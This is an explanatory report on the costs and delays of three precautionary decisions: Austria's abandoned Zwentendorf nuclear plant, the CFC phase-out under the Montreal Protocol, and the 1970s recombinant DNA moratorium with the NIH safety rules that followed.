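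The financial loss depends on how much more the replacement electricity cost than running Zwentendorf would have. Every 0.10 schillings of difference per kilowatt-hour adds 485 million schillings a year. Over 30 years at 80 per cent of capacity, the plant would have produced about 145 TWh. A difference of 0.10 schillings would therefore mean a loss of 14.5 billion schillings before discounting, and a difference of 0.30 schillings would mean three times as much.

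But it is far from certain that the plant would have run for 30 years. Chernobyl might have turned Austrians against a working reactor, and Italy closed its nuclear plants after a 1987 referendum. If Zwentendorf had run for only seven years, it would have made about 34 TWh, worth 3.4 billion schillings at a difference of 0.10 schillings per kWh. The loss from the vote could therefore have been smaller or much larger than the price of the plant.

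These sums still leave out most of the benefits of stopping. Austria avoided having to store spent fuel and dismantle a radioactive plant. Villages near the proposed waste site in the Alps had refused to take the waste, and Meadows writes that Hungary, Egypt and China had too. Jarvis and colleagues put waste and accident risk in Germany at $3 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, Austria would have saved only about $15 million a year, but the true figure was probably higher because it had just one reactor and nowhere to put the waste.

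### The coal plant at Dürnrohr

The vote did not lead to the blackouts that Zwentendorf's supporters had warned of. But Verbund, the state-owned electricity company, had planned on the reactor's output and needed more capacity. It turned to a coal plant at Dürnrohr, close enough to use the power lines already built for Zwentendorf. Hausensteiner says the coal plant entered service in 1987, while another account gives 1985 or 1986. Its first unit ran until the end of April 2015, and its operator planned to start dismantling the equipment in January 2022, according to VERBUND's *Block 1 in Dürnrohr is being gutted* (2021).

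The usual figures for Zwentendorf all leave out the cost of building Dürnrohr, the clearest expense that followed from the vote. If growing demand would eventually have required another power station anyway, only the cost of paying for it sooner should count. Reusing the power lines also preserved some of the value of the original investment.

Coal also harmed health and the climate. If it had replaced all 4.85 TWh, it would have added about 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 120 deaths a year, at the rates the WePlanet report used for Germany. These figures are best treated as upper limits. Dürnrohr had equipment to clean its exhaust gases, and Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so coal may have replaced only some of the missing output. In the first years after the vote, Dürnrohr also supplied nothing, so the replacement must have come from existing plants, imports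 or lower demand.

### What did seven years of mothballing buy?

After the ban, the owners mothballed the reactor so that they could still start it, because some expected politicians to change their minds. Most of the 200 or so staff stayed. They simulated the plant's operation, and they took pipes apart and sealed the ends in plastic to prevent rust.

The spending kept open the chance to start the reactor without rebuilding it or training a new crew. For a while this seemed reasonable, because the 1978 vote had been close, powerful unions wanted another one, and the upkeep was probably cheap compared with the value of the electricity. On the assumptions above, seven years of wages would have cost 0.7 billion schillings. At a saving of 0.10 schillings per kilowatt-hour, the reactor would have recovered that in about a year and a half.

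Maintenance kept the plant ready, but starting it required a change in the law. When parliament failed to agree on a second referendum in March 1985, the owners had little reason to keep paying, and they decided that month to liquidate the company. The Chernobyl accident happened 13 months later. The owners never got to start the plant they had paid to maintain, but their decision to keep it ready should be judged by the odds before 1985.

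The careful upkeep had one unintended benefit. It preserved a nearly complete reactor building, where German technicians later practised maintenance and repairs.

### Why there was no radioactive clean-up

In 1978 Zwentendorf had its fuel, but the operators had not received the final licence or begun the trial run. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. Once a reactor starts, splitting uranium atoms produces substances in the fuel that are much more radioactive, and the neutrons released make the surrounding steel radioactive too. Even a trial run at very low power would have started this process. Because the reactor never ran, the owners could sell the fuel and open up the reactor without the shielding and waste disposal that a used one requires.

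By the time of the vote, almost all the construction money was spent, which a decision in 1971 would have prevented. But the operators had not yet created the main long-term liability, the spent fuel and contaminated building that Austria would have had by 1980. Meadows mentions rumours that they had secretly tested the reactor, but the sale of the fuel and the later training inside the plant make this unlikely.

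The owners recovered only some of their investment by selling parts to other power stations, and most of the equipment stayed in the plant. They considered converting the plant to burn gas but rejected this as too expensive. Many of the technicians moved to Dürnrohr, and others took their skills to nuclear plants in Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Brazil. The regional energy company EVN bought the site in 2005 and has since used it for solar panels, training, guided tours and music festivals. It keeps the land in reserve for a future power station.

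### Who bore the loss?

The plant's owner sued for 7.2 billion schillings in compensation, plus demolition costs and interest. A district court rejected the claim in 1982, partly because the plant had never received an operating licence. In 1983 the Constitutional Court upheld the ban, reasoning that the state had restricted the plant's use but had not taken the plant away. A regional court nevertheless ruled in 1984 that the owner was due compensation. In OGH (1985), the Supreme Court asked the Constitutional Court whether it was fair for one company to bear the whole burden of a law that benefited everyone.

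The court held in VfGH (1986) that the burden fell on the public anyway. Verbund, which was federally owned, held half of the company, and seven publicly owned provincial utilities held the rest. Compensation would only have moved money from one part of the public sector to another, so the court did not require it. Parliament had already helped Verbund in December 1979, because Verbund's loss on Zwentendorf would otherwise have wiped out its capital and left it insolvent.

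## Was giving up CFCs as cheap as it is remembered?

Giving up CFCs was cheap for most uses but expensive for a few. Most users found substitutes that worked about as well and did far less harm, whereas Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear power with coal. Makers of hairspray and circuit boards switched quickly, and some saved money. Drivers, owners of large buildings and, years later, Americans with asthma paid more. The total cost is uncertain because, although economists have checked some early forecasts against later prices, the totals people quote are still forecasts. For the United States, they range from about $1 billion to almost $100 billion.

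### How CFCs destroy ozone

In 1928 chemists working for General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and cost little to make. The chemical company DuPont perfected the manufacturing process with General Motors. DuPont and its competitors later found many other uses for them. CFCs pushed hairspray out of cans, formed the bubbles in plastic foam, cleaned circuit boards and cooled cars.

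CFCs are also very stable, which is why they do harm. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. At that height the light is strong enough to split off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then gives it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine comes out unchanged and can repeat the process, so one chlorine atom can destroy a large number of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

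### From spray cans to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, described the danger to the ozone layer in 1974. They called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and household sprays, which then caused about half of the world's ozone-damaging emissions. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of consumer products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. US agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Almost every American company had switched by then, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who helped run the later treaty. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands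 also passed bans, but most of Europe kept using CFC sprays.

Interest then faded. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider controls in 1980, but in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from well over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. Growing sales of refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam made up for the fall in CFC use in aerosols.

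In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a loss nobody had predicted. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989, and required cuts from that level of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. It also froze the use of halons, a related group of fire-fighting gases. Governments signed before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss, though aircraft measurements supplied strong evidence soon afterwards.

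The treaty was too weak to solve the problem. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), written by the treaty's expert panels, calculated that even if every country complied, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from about 3 parts per billion to about 8 by 2050. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and they later brought the deadline for rich countries forward to the end of 1995. This makes it harder to compare forecast costs with actual costs, because the best-known early forecasts were for a 50 per cent cut, not a full phase-out.

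### What replaced CFCs, use by use

**Aerosols** were the easiest products to switch. Manufacturers could use hydrocarbon gases, which were already available and cheaper than CFCs, or sell the product as a pump spray, stick or roll-on. The saving was large enough that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while telling their own governments that no alternatives existed. Only a few products, mainly medical inhalers, needed CFCs for longer.

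Solvents made up about 16 per cent of world CFC use in the late 1980s. Electronics factories used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and DuPont hoped to sell them a new chemical that would work in the same machines, but the factories didn't wait for it. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based process that cleaned as well as CFC-113. Other companies changed the way they soldered so that boards needed no cleaning at all. That idea came partly from engineers at a Ford factory in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive soldering flux from local plants. Some of the new methods needed new machines, but cleaning was a tiny part of the price of a finished product.

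**Foams** accounted for about a quarter of CFC use. Makers of soft foam could cut back with existing methods. American makers of foam food packaging agreed to stop using CFCs within a year, and some moved first to HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC). HCFCs still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. CFCs were harder to replace in rigid insulating foam, because the gas trapped in its bubbles helps to keep heat in. Builders could use other materials, but they needed thicker walls for the same insulation, so a quick switch depended on HCFCs.

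Refrigeration and fixed air conditioning needed new chemicals and, in many cases, new equipment. Most makers of household refrigerators in the United States chose HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine. Owners could keep their old refrigerators, since fewer than 5 per cent ever needed more refrigerant. The 80,000 or so chillers that cooled large American buildings were a bigger problem, because they leaked and their owners expected them to last more than 20 years. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman 1994), a study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost of converting one at $10,000 to well over $100,000. An owner who replaced a working chiller early was left with a stranded asset.

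Giving up CFCs affected the most people through their car air conditioning. Car makers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a before any factory was producing it commercially, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants. New models used it from 1992, with redesigned parts. But Americans still owned about 140 million vehicles that ran on CFC-12. Converting one cost about $433 on average, so most drivers were likely to keep buying CFC-12 as it became scarce. Topping up a leaking system cost $20 to $40 in 1991 and about $100 by 1994.

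In 1989 the expert panels expected changes in products and processes to replace 60 per cent of CFC use by 2000, with HCFCs and HFCs replacing the rest. The 60 per cent estimate proved too low. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 other technologies, better containment or doing without had replaced about 85 per cent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, while HFCs and similar compounds had replaced only 15 per cent.

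### What people expected to pay

In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that businesses connected with CFCs added $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Industry's early warnings, including this one, did not estimate the cost of switching. The figures give the size of the industries involved, which would equal the loss only if Americans had stopped buying products such as refrigerators and hairspray.

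Later forecasts tried to estimate the cost of the change itself, but they differed in scope. Palmer and Quinn's *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (1981), written at the research institute RAND, examined a simple cap on production. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) covered the Montreal Protocol as signed in 1987, and a 1992 study for the agency covered a full phase-out. Lieberman counted only refrigeration and air conditioning.

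| Forecast for the United States | Policy | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Quinn | Production capped at the 1980 level | 1980–1990 | $275–342 million |
| EPA, 1988 | 50 per cent cut, halon freeze | To 2000 | $1.1–2.9 billion |
| EPA, 1988 | 50 per cent cut, halon freeze | To 2075 | $21 billion |
| EPA, 1992, as quoted by Lieberman | Full phase-out | To 2000 | $9 billion |
| Lieberman | Full phase-out, cooling only | 1994–2003 | $44.5–99.4 billion |

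The figures use dollars of different years, and the 1988 ones are discounted, so only large differences mean much. Some of those differences arise because the estimates cover different policies, and a full phase-out must cost more than a 50 per cent cut. The EPA's estimate of the cost to 2000 would fall from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion if a few key industries, such as car repair, electronics and hospitals, adapted quickly.

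Lieberman's total also includes money that should not count as a social cost. The largest item, $28 billion to $42 billion, assumes that each of the 140 million cars needs two services over the decade, each costing $100 to $150 more. Much of that increase was the price of the refrigerant. CFC-12 had risen from under $1 a pound to as much as $20 at retail, and a car could need three pounds, so the gas alone could add nearly $60. CFC-12 still cost about the same to make, so the higher price was mostly a transfer from drivers to the government, through tax, and to whoever had CFCs to sell. The mechanic's extra time and the recycling equipment were real costs.

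The top of the range also includes $32.1 billion for electricity, on the assumption that the new refrigerants would make equipment less efficient. Lieberman admitted that government and industry studies had found little or no loss of efficiency, and he set the lower bound for this cost at zero. Without electricity, the highest estimate falls to $67.3 billion. The study also contains a smaller error in its figures for shops. Converting the equipment of 200,000 businesses at $250 to $500 each would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the study gives ten times that.

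Even so, Lieberman was right that the cost of cooling was large and had received little attention in the official debate. *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, a later trade-journal article by a DuPont author, also called the costs high and expected tens of billions of dollars more to follow.

The expected benefits were far larger than any of these sums. The EPA valued the 1987 treaty's benefits to Americans at $3.6 trillion, nearly all from avoided skin cancers, many of them fatal. This estimate rests on an extreme counterfactual, in which CFC use grows until 2050, the world loses half its ozone by the end of the century and governments do nothing. People would surely have acted at some point. But benefits a hundred times smaller would still exceed the EPA's $21 billion, and a thirtieth of the estimate, about $119 billion, would exceed Lieberman's highest figure.

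### What did Hammitt find?

*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compares two sets of American forecasts with what happened to prices. The earlier set came from RAND in May 1986, 16 months before the treaty, in *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986). James Hammitt, an economist, worked on RAND's CFC research at the time and co-wrote that report. The later set came from the EPA's analysis of August 1988.

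Hammitt inferred the cost of cutting CFCs from their market price. Suppose CFC-12 sells for $7 a kilogram, including tax. A factory that can do without a kilogram for $5 will do so, and one that would have to spend $9 will buy the gas. The price is therefore roughly what it cost to give up the last kilogram that anyone gave up. As the limits tightened and the price rose, Hammitt could trace how this marginal cost grew with the size of the cut.

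The results differed by compound:

- For CFC-11 and CFC-12, used mainly in foams and cooling, the 1986 forecast was much too high. At $6 to $8 a kilogram, consumption was already 40 to 60 per cent below what it would otherwise have been.
- For CFC-113, the electronics solvent, the 1986 forecast was slightly too low.
- The 1988 forecast was too low overall, although its pessimistic version was about right for the cuts achieved in 1990 and 1991.

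*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), which used an earlier draft of the study, explains the last result. Governments sped up the phase-out after the EPA had estimated its cost, so users had to make deep cuts before cheaper methods were ready. The paper also compares the CFC rules with other regulations. Of 25 rules, officials had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated 6, so CFCs fit a common but not universal pattern.

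The common belief that everyone overestimated the cost of giving up CFCs is only partly true. It holds for two important compounds and for forecasts made before the treaty. Once the treaty existed and chemical companies were competing to find substitutes, official forecasts of the cost became too low.

Multiplying the whole cut by the final marginal cost would also overstate the total cost, because the first kilograms were much cheaper to give up than the last. Americans used about 300 million kilograms of CFCs a year. If they gave up half, and the cost of giving up each kilogram rose steadily from nothing to $5.50 (the increase in price from about $1.50 to $7), the average was $2.75 and the total roughly $400 million a year. That is more than the EPA's highest forecast to 2000, which averages about $240 million a year, and less than a tenth of Lieberman's lowest. But this estimate covers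 only the first half of the phase-out. The second half included most of the car air conditioners and chillers, and UNEP's experts had warned that the final reductions might be very expensive.

### Did DuPont support the ban because it could sell the replacements?

DuPont fought controls on CFCs for a decade, then supported international limits in September 1986. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The company said it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it also saw a chance to make money.

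The argument starts with the aerosol ban, which left American producers with too many factories. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than ten years, and by the 1980s the business earned little. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and they were so difficult to make that only a handful of large companies could compete. Customers could afford the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but nobody would pay it while CFCs were still on sale. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete". Only a government could create a market for them, by restricting CFCs.

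The argument also explains why DuPont wanted a treaty, which would bind its foreign competitors too. When the United States acted alone on aerosols, American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market, while European companies kept selling.

General Motors patented CFCs around 1929, so the original patents had expired decades before the treaty. These dates contradict the claim, made by some of the treaty's critics, that chemical companies invented the ozone problem because their CFC patents were running out. DuPont's officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part in the decision.

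Profit alone cannot explain the timing, though. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s and knew that they would need government help, yet it stopped paying for the research in the early 1980s. The discovery of the ozone hole then changed the situation. In 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and EPA officials were saying publicly that only an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the industry's lobby group believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted decisively to prevent them. That summer, DuPont's own scientists also calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss.

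DuPont's behaviour during the talks suggests that it was partly trying to limit its losses. It wanted 20 to 30 years to switch from CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten, and it accepted a 50 per cent cut by treaty because it feared a faster ban at home. A company sure of large profits from the substitutes would have had less reason to ask for delay.

The profits were uncertain too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told legislators that toxicity data on the new chemicals were still incomplete. The electronics industry switched to cleaning with water or to methods that needed no cleaning, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress limited them, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs.

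Most likely, the ozone hole and the threat of American law forced DuPont to choose, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a global treaty the most attractive option. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and economic interest were all necessary. They show that DuPont expected to gain, but they give no figures for what it earned. Any extra profit would be a transfer from its customers, so it would not make the switch cheaper for society, although the prospect of profit did make the switch easier to agree on.

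### Rules that lowered the cost

The United States limited the amount of CFCs that companies could produce and import, and left it to the market to determine who used them. The EPA gave tradable allowances to the five American producers and to importers in proportion to their business in 1986, according to staff at the FTC Bureau of Economics, part of the US competition authority. As supplies shrank, prices rose, and users who could switch cheaply did so first.

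The saving can be large. For example, two factories might each use 10 kilograms and have to halve their combined use. One can switch for $2 a kilogram and the other for $12. If both cut 5 kilograms, the cost is $10 plus $60, or $70. If the first cuts all 10 and the second cuts none, the cost is $20. In the review by Harrington and colleagues, officials had overestimated the cost or underestimated the cut in pollution for every rule that used such incentives.

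Free allowances let the companies that held them profit from the shortage of CFCs. The EPA expected CFC users to pay these companies an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000, and warned that those profits might tempt producers to hold back substitutes. A tax recovered some of the money. It began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the CFCs themselves, according to the ILSR, an American research group that studies local economies.

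Staged deadlines let people replace much of their equipment when it wore out. UNEP's experts warned that switching in much less than ten years would cost substantially more, because owners would have to abandon working machines. The rules also ended only the production of CFCs, so existing chillers and car air conditioners could keep running on recycled gas. Within a year of car makers approving the first recycling machines, garages and dealers had bought more than $2 billion worth of them. When DuPont offered to stop producing CFCs a year early, the EPA feared a shortage and persuaded it to continue.

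Exemptions covered uses that were important for health or safety and had no acceptable substitute, so the few per cent of CFC use that was hardest to replace did not delay the phase-out of the rest.

Governments also agreed to review the treaty at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology panel included engineers from companies and armed forces that were giving up CFCs, and they knew which methods worked. Members of its halon committee helped end the release of halon in tests and training, which had accounted for 90 per cent of halon emissions. Governments then felt able to end halon production in rich countries by 1994, two years before CFC production. The review made the treaty a good example of what Collingridge called a correctable decision, because governments that had set the limits too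 loosely in 1987 could tighten them within three years.

Rich countries used more than 80 per cent of CFCs, but use in poorer countries was growing fast, and the gases do the same damage wherever people release them. The EPA calculated that if the United States had made its cuts alone, Americans would have received $1.4 trillion in benefits instead of $3.6 trillion, at the same cost of $21 billion. From 1990 the Multilateral Fund paid developing countries the agreed extra cost of switching, which was roughly their transfer cost. These countries also had at least ten more years to make the cuts, and the treaty's limits on trade with non-members gave them a reason to join. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

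### Costs that came later or fell on a few

The ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, according to *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) by IGSD, which campaigns for the treaty. That is the date for Antarctica, where recovery will take longest. But some costs appeared only after most people had stopped paying attention.

Crime was one of the costs of giving up CFCs. By 1994, high taxes and tight supplies had created a black market in the United States. A more serious breach emerged in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Later measurements showed that about half of the increase came from eastern China, where foam makers had been using illegally made CFC-11. The chemical was cheap, which had made the switch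 hard to start and also made it hard to enforce. Emissions fell again by 2019.

Another cost fell on people with asthma. American inhalers containing albuterol, the standard drug for relieving attacks, used CFCs under an exemption until the end of 2008. The replacements used an HFC and were under patent, so patients lost access to cheap generics. Jena and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015 that privately insured patients paid an average of about $14 per prescription in 2004, $25 in 2008 and $21 in 2010. Use fell slightly as a result. Much of the increase was a transfer to drug companies, but patients who went without an inhaler suffered a real loss. Inhalers accounted for a tiny share of CFC emissions, so the benefit to the ozone layer was very small compared with the cost to these patients.

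The largest delayed cost comes from HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The EPA's 1988 analysis listed unknown hazards from the replacement chemicals among the costs it could not quantify, and the car industry already had doubts about HFC-134a in the 1990s. *The Social Costs of Hydrofluorocarbons and the Large Climate Benefits* (Tan, Rennels and Parthum, 2023) still noted a lack of estimates of the damage that HFCs do.

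Switching to HFCs was still better for the climate than keeping CFCs. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the planet about as much as 10,200 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of HFC-134a about as much as 1,300. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals were preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But air conditioning use has grown so much that HFCs have become a climate problem too.

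In 2016 governments therefore added the Kigali Amendment to the treaty, which commits them to cutting HFCs by at least 80 per cent over about three decades. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all member countries have met their first targets. Owners and manufacturers are now paying for a second switch. The main replacement for HFC-134a in cars sold for $75 to $80 a kilogram when C2ES (2017), an American climate policy group, checked its price, compared with less than $2 for CFCs in the 1980s. However, a car needs only about half a kilogram of refrigerant.

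The cost of the second switch will depend on its speed. IGSD's *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) argues that a fast phase-down is cheaper than a slow one, which seems to contradict UNEP's 1989 warning about rushing, though both can be right. Scrapping working machines early is wasteful, but so is installing new ones that need a gas that will soon go out of production. The second kind of waste is the greater danger in countries where most people are still buying their first air conditioner.

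Those countries again need help to pay. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during negotiations in Kigali in November 2026 that the treaty's experts estimated the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, according to *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) from the Spanish-language news site EcoPortal. If that figure is correct, it covers little more than half of the lower estimate.

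## How much did the recombinant DNA moratorium and the NIH rules slow the science?

The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 lasted seven months, but the safety rules that followed stayed strict for almost four years. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee that oversaw the rules, thought they had set the research back by two or three years at most. His estimate, from the December 2000 foreword to Donald Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and the dates suggest that much of the field lost less time. The loss was almost entirely one of time, because nobody had to abandon existing plants or replace materials already in use.

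### What recombinant DNA is

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Scientists usually copy it in *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that grows easily in laboratories. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. To add frog DNA to a plasmid, for example, a scientist cuts both with an enzyme called *Eco*RI, which leaves short matching ends that stick together. The frog DNA can then close the ring, and another enzyme seals the joins. The scientist puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which divides to form a clone, a colony in which every cell carries the same piece of frog DNA. If the bacteria can read the inserted gene, they will also make its protein.

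The first safety concerns arose before the method was this simple. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, feared that bacteria carrying its genes might settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Berg was indignant at first, but after talking to colleagues he could not rule out the danger, and he postponed the experiment.

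Joining DNA then required six enzymes, which probably no other laboratory had. Mertz soon found a way to do it with two. She told the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, in *Science, Interrupted* (2025), that a bright high-school student could now manage it. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the simpler method to join two bacterial plasmids and copy the result in *E. coli*. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. The historian Doogab Yi argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that the frog experiment did most to change opinion. It persuaded some people that dangerous genes could cross between species, and others that bacteria could become factories for drugs.

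### The halt of 1974 and the meeting at Asilomar

Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, and scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when they did not already have it
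- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. The halt therefore covered part of the field, although some later accounts describe it as a stop to all recombinant DNA research. Grace's case study for an AI safety institute, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), found that scientists everywhere observed the halt even though many disagreed with it and nobody enforced it.

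About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should come next. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a disorderly meeting in which specialists on viruses, plasmids and animal cells each suspected the others of wanting to restrict their work. On the third evening, a lawyer explained what might happen to scientists and universities if the research hurt someone. Berg's organising committee stayed up that night writing a statement, and the next morning a large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards.

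Only four or five people voted against the final statement. They included Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for a halt the previous summer. The next day a new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), adopted the statement as interim rules.

### Matching containment to risk

The participants had agreed that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, a principle that *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (2020) quotes from the meeting. NIH turned it into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, to keep organisms in the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, to make sure that any escaped bacteria would die. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,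 1973-1980* describes the levels as follows:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating fine sprays |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
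| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that scientists had also tested by feeding it to animals |

A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. If someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about ten bacteria should survive. The weakened strains later proved hardier than their designers believed, according to Grace, so the real safety margin was smaller.

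The ranking of experiments relied mostly on guesswork. Scientists at Asilomar were especially worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone random fragments of an organism's genome, because the fragments might include hidden viruses. They considered mammalian DNA the most likely to carry something that could infect people. As a result, some of the most medically promising work needed the strictest containment, which few laboratories had.

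### Who had to follow the rules?

NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most American research in the field, and scientists who ignored the rules risked losing their grants. The clearest example is Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 used recombinant DNA without permission on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH penalised his existing grants and made new ones harder for him to get for three years.

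Companies did not depend on grants, so the NIH rules did not bind them. Grace reports that they complied anyway, more carefully than most universities, because they had more money for safety and good reasons to avoid an accident. The main evidence is the recollection of David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, which is weaker evidence than an inspection record. But by 1980, Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily sending the RAC their plans for large-scale production.

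Researchers could only partly avoid the restrictions by moving abroad. Britain had written its own guidelines, and European advisers left each country to choose between the British and American versions, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025). Walters writes that the industrialised countries later relaxed their rules at about the same time as one another. American laboratories were therefore less likely to lose the whole field to foreign competitors than if only NIH had acted.

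Scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to wait some months longer than others. In 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old opponent of Harvard, tried to get the city council to stop the research. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to suspend work at the P3 level while a board of eight citizens studied the question. The board accepted most of the NIH rules. In February 1977 the council allowed the work to resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* (1977) reported.

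### The race to clone insulin

The effect of the rules is easiest to see in the race to make human insulin in bacteria, where three groups each dealt with them differently.

Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF began with the rat insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher there, put rat insulin DNA into the plasmid pBR322. NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich did not realise that approval and certification were separate steps. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones, and showed that one of them contained part of the insulin gene. It later destroyed the clones.

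The group's published paper described the same work with a certified plasmid, pMB9. Yi notes that the group would have had to finish within three weeks of the certification, so some people suspected that it had not done the experiment as described. If the paper was accurate, obeying the rule delayed the group by a few months at most. The episode also showed how weak supervision was inside a laboratory. An observer in Boyer's laboratory during the race wrote that young scientists there considered it almost fashionable not to know the rules.

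The rules were a bigger obstacle to work with human DNA, since they required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which had already been caught up in the Cambridge dispute, went to Britain to use a P4 laboratory. According to Yi, the group obtained only rat genes there.

Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and he avoided it by using a synthetic insulin gene. Genentech, which he and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in April 1976, arranged in February 1977 for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build the gene chemically. NIH's strictest rules were meant for natural DNA that might contain unknown viral genes. A synthetic gene contains only the sequence that the chemists chose, so those rules did not apply. Riggs later said that the controversy had influenced the switch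 to a synthetic gene.

Genentech tested the method on somatostatin, a hormone smaller than insulin, and announced its success in December 1977. In September 1978, before NIH had relaxed its rules, Genentech's scientists used their synthetic gene to make human insulin in bacteria, and Eli Lilly signed a contract with the company.

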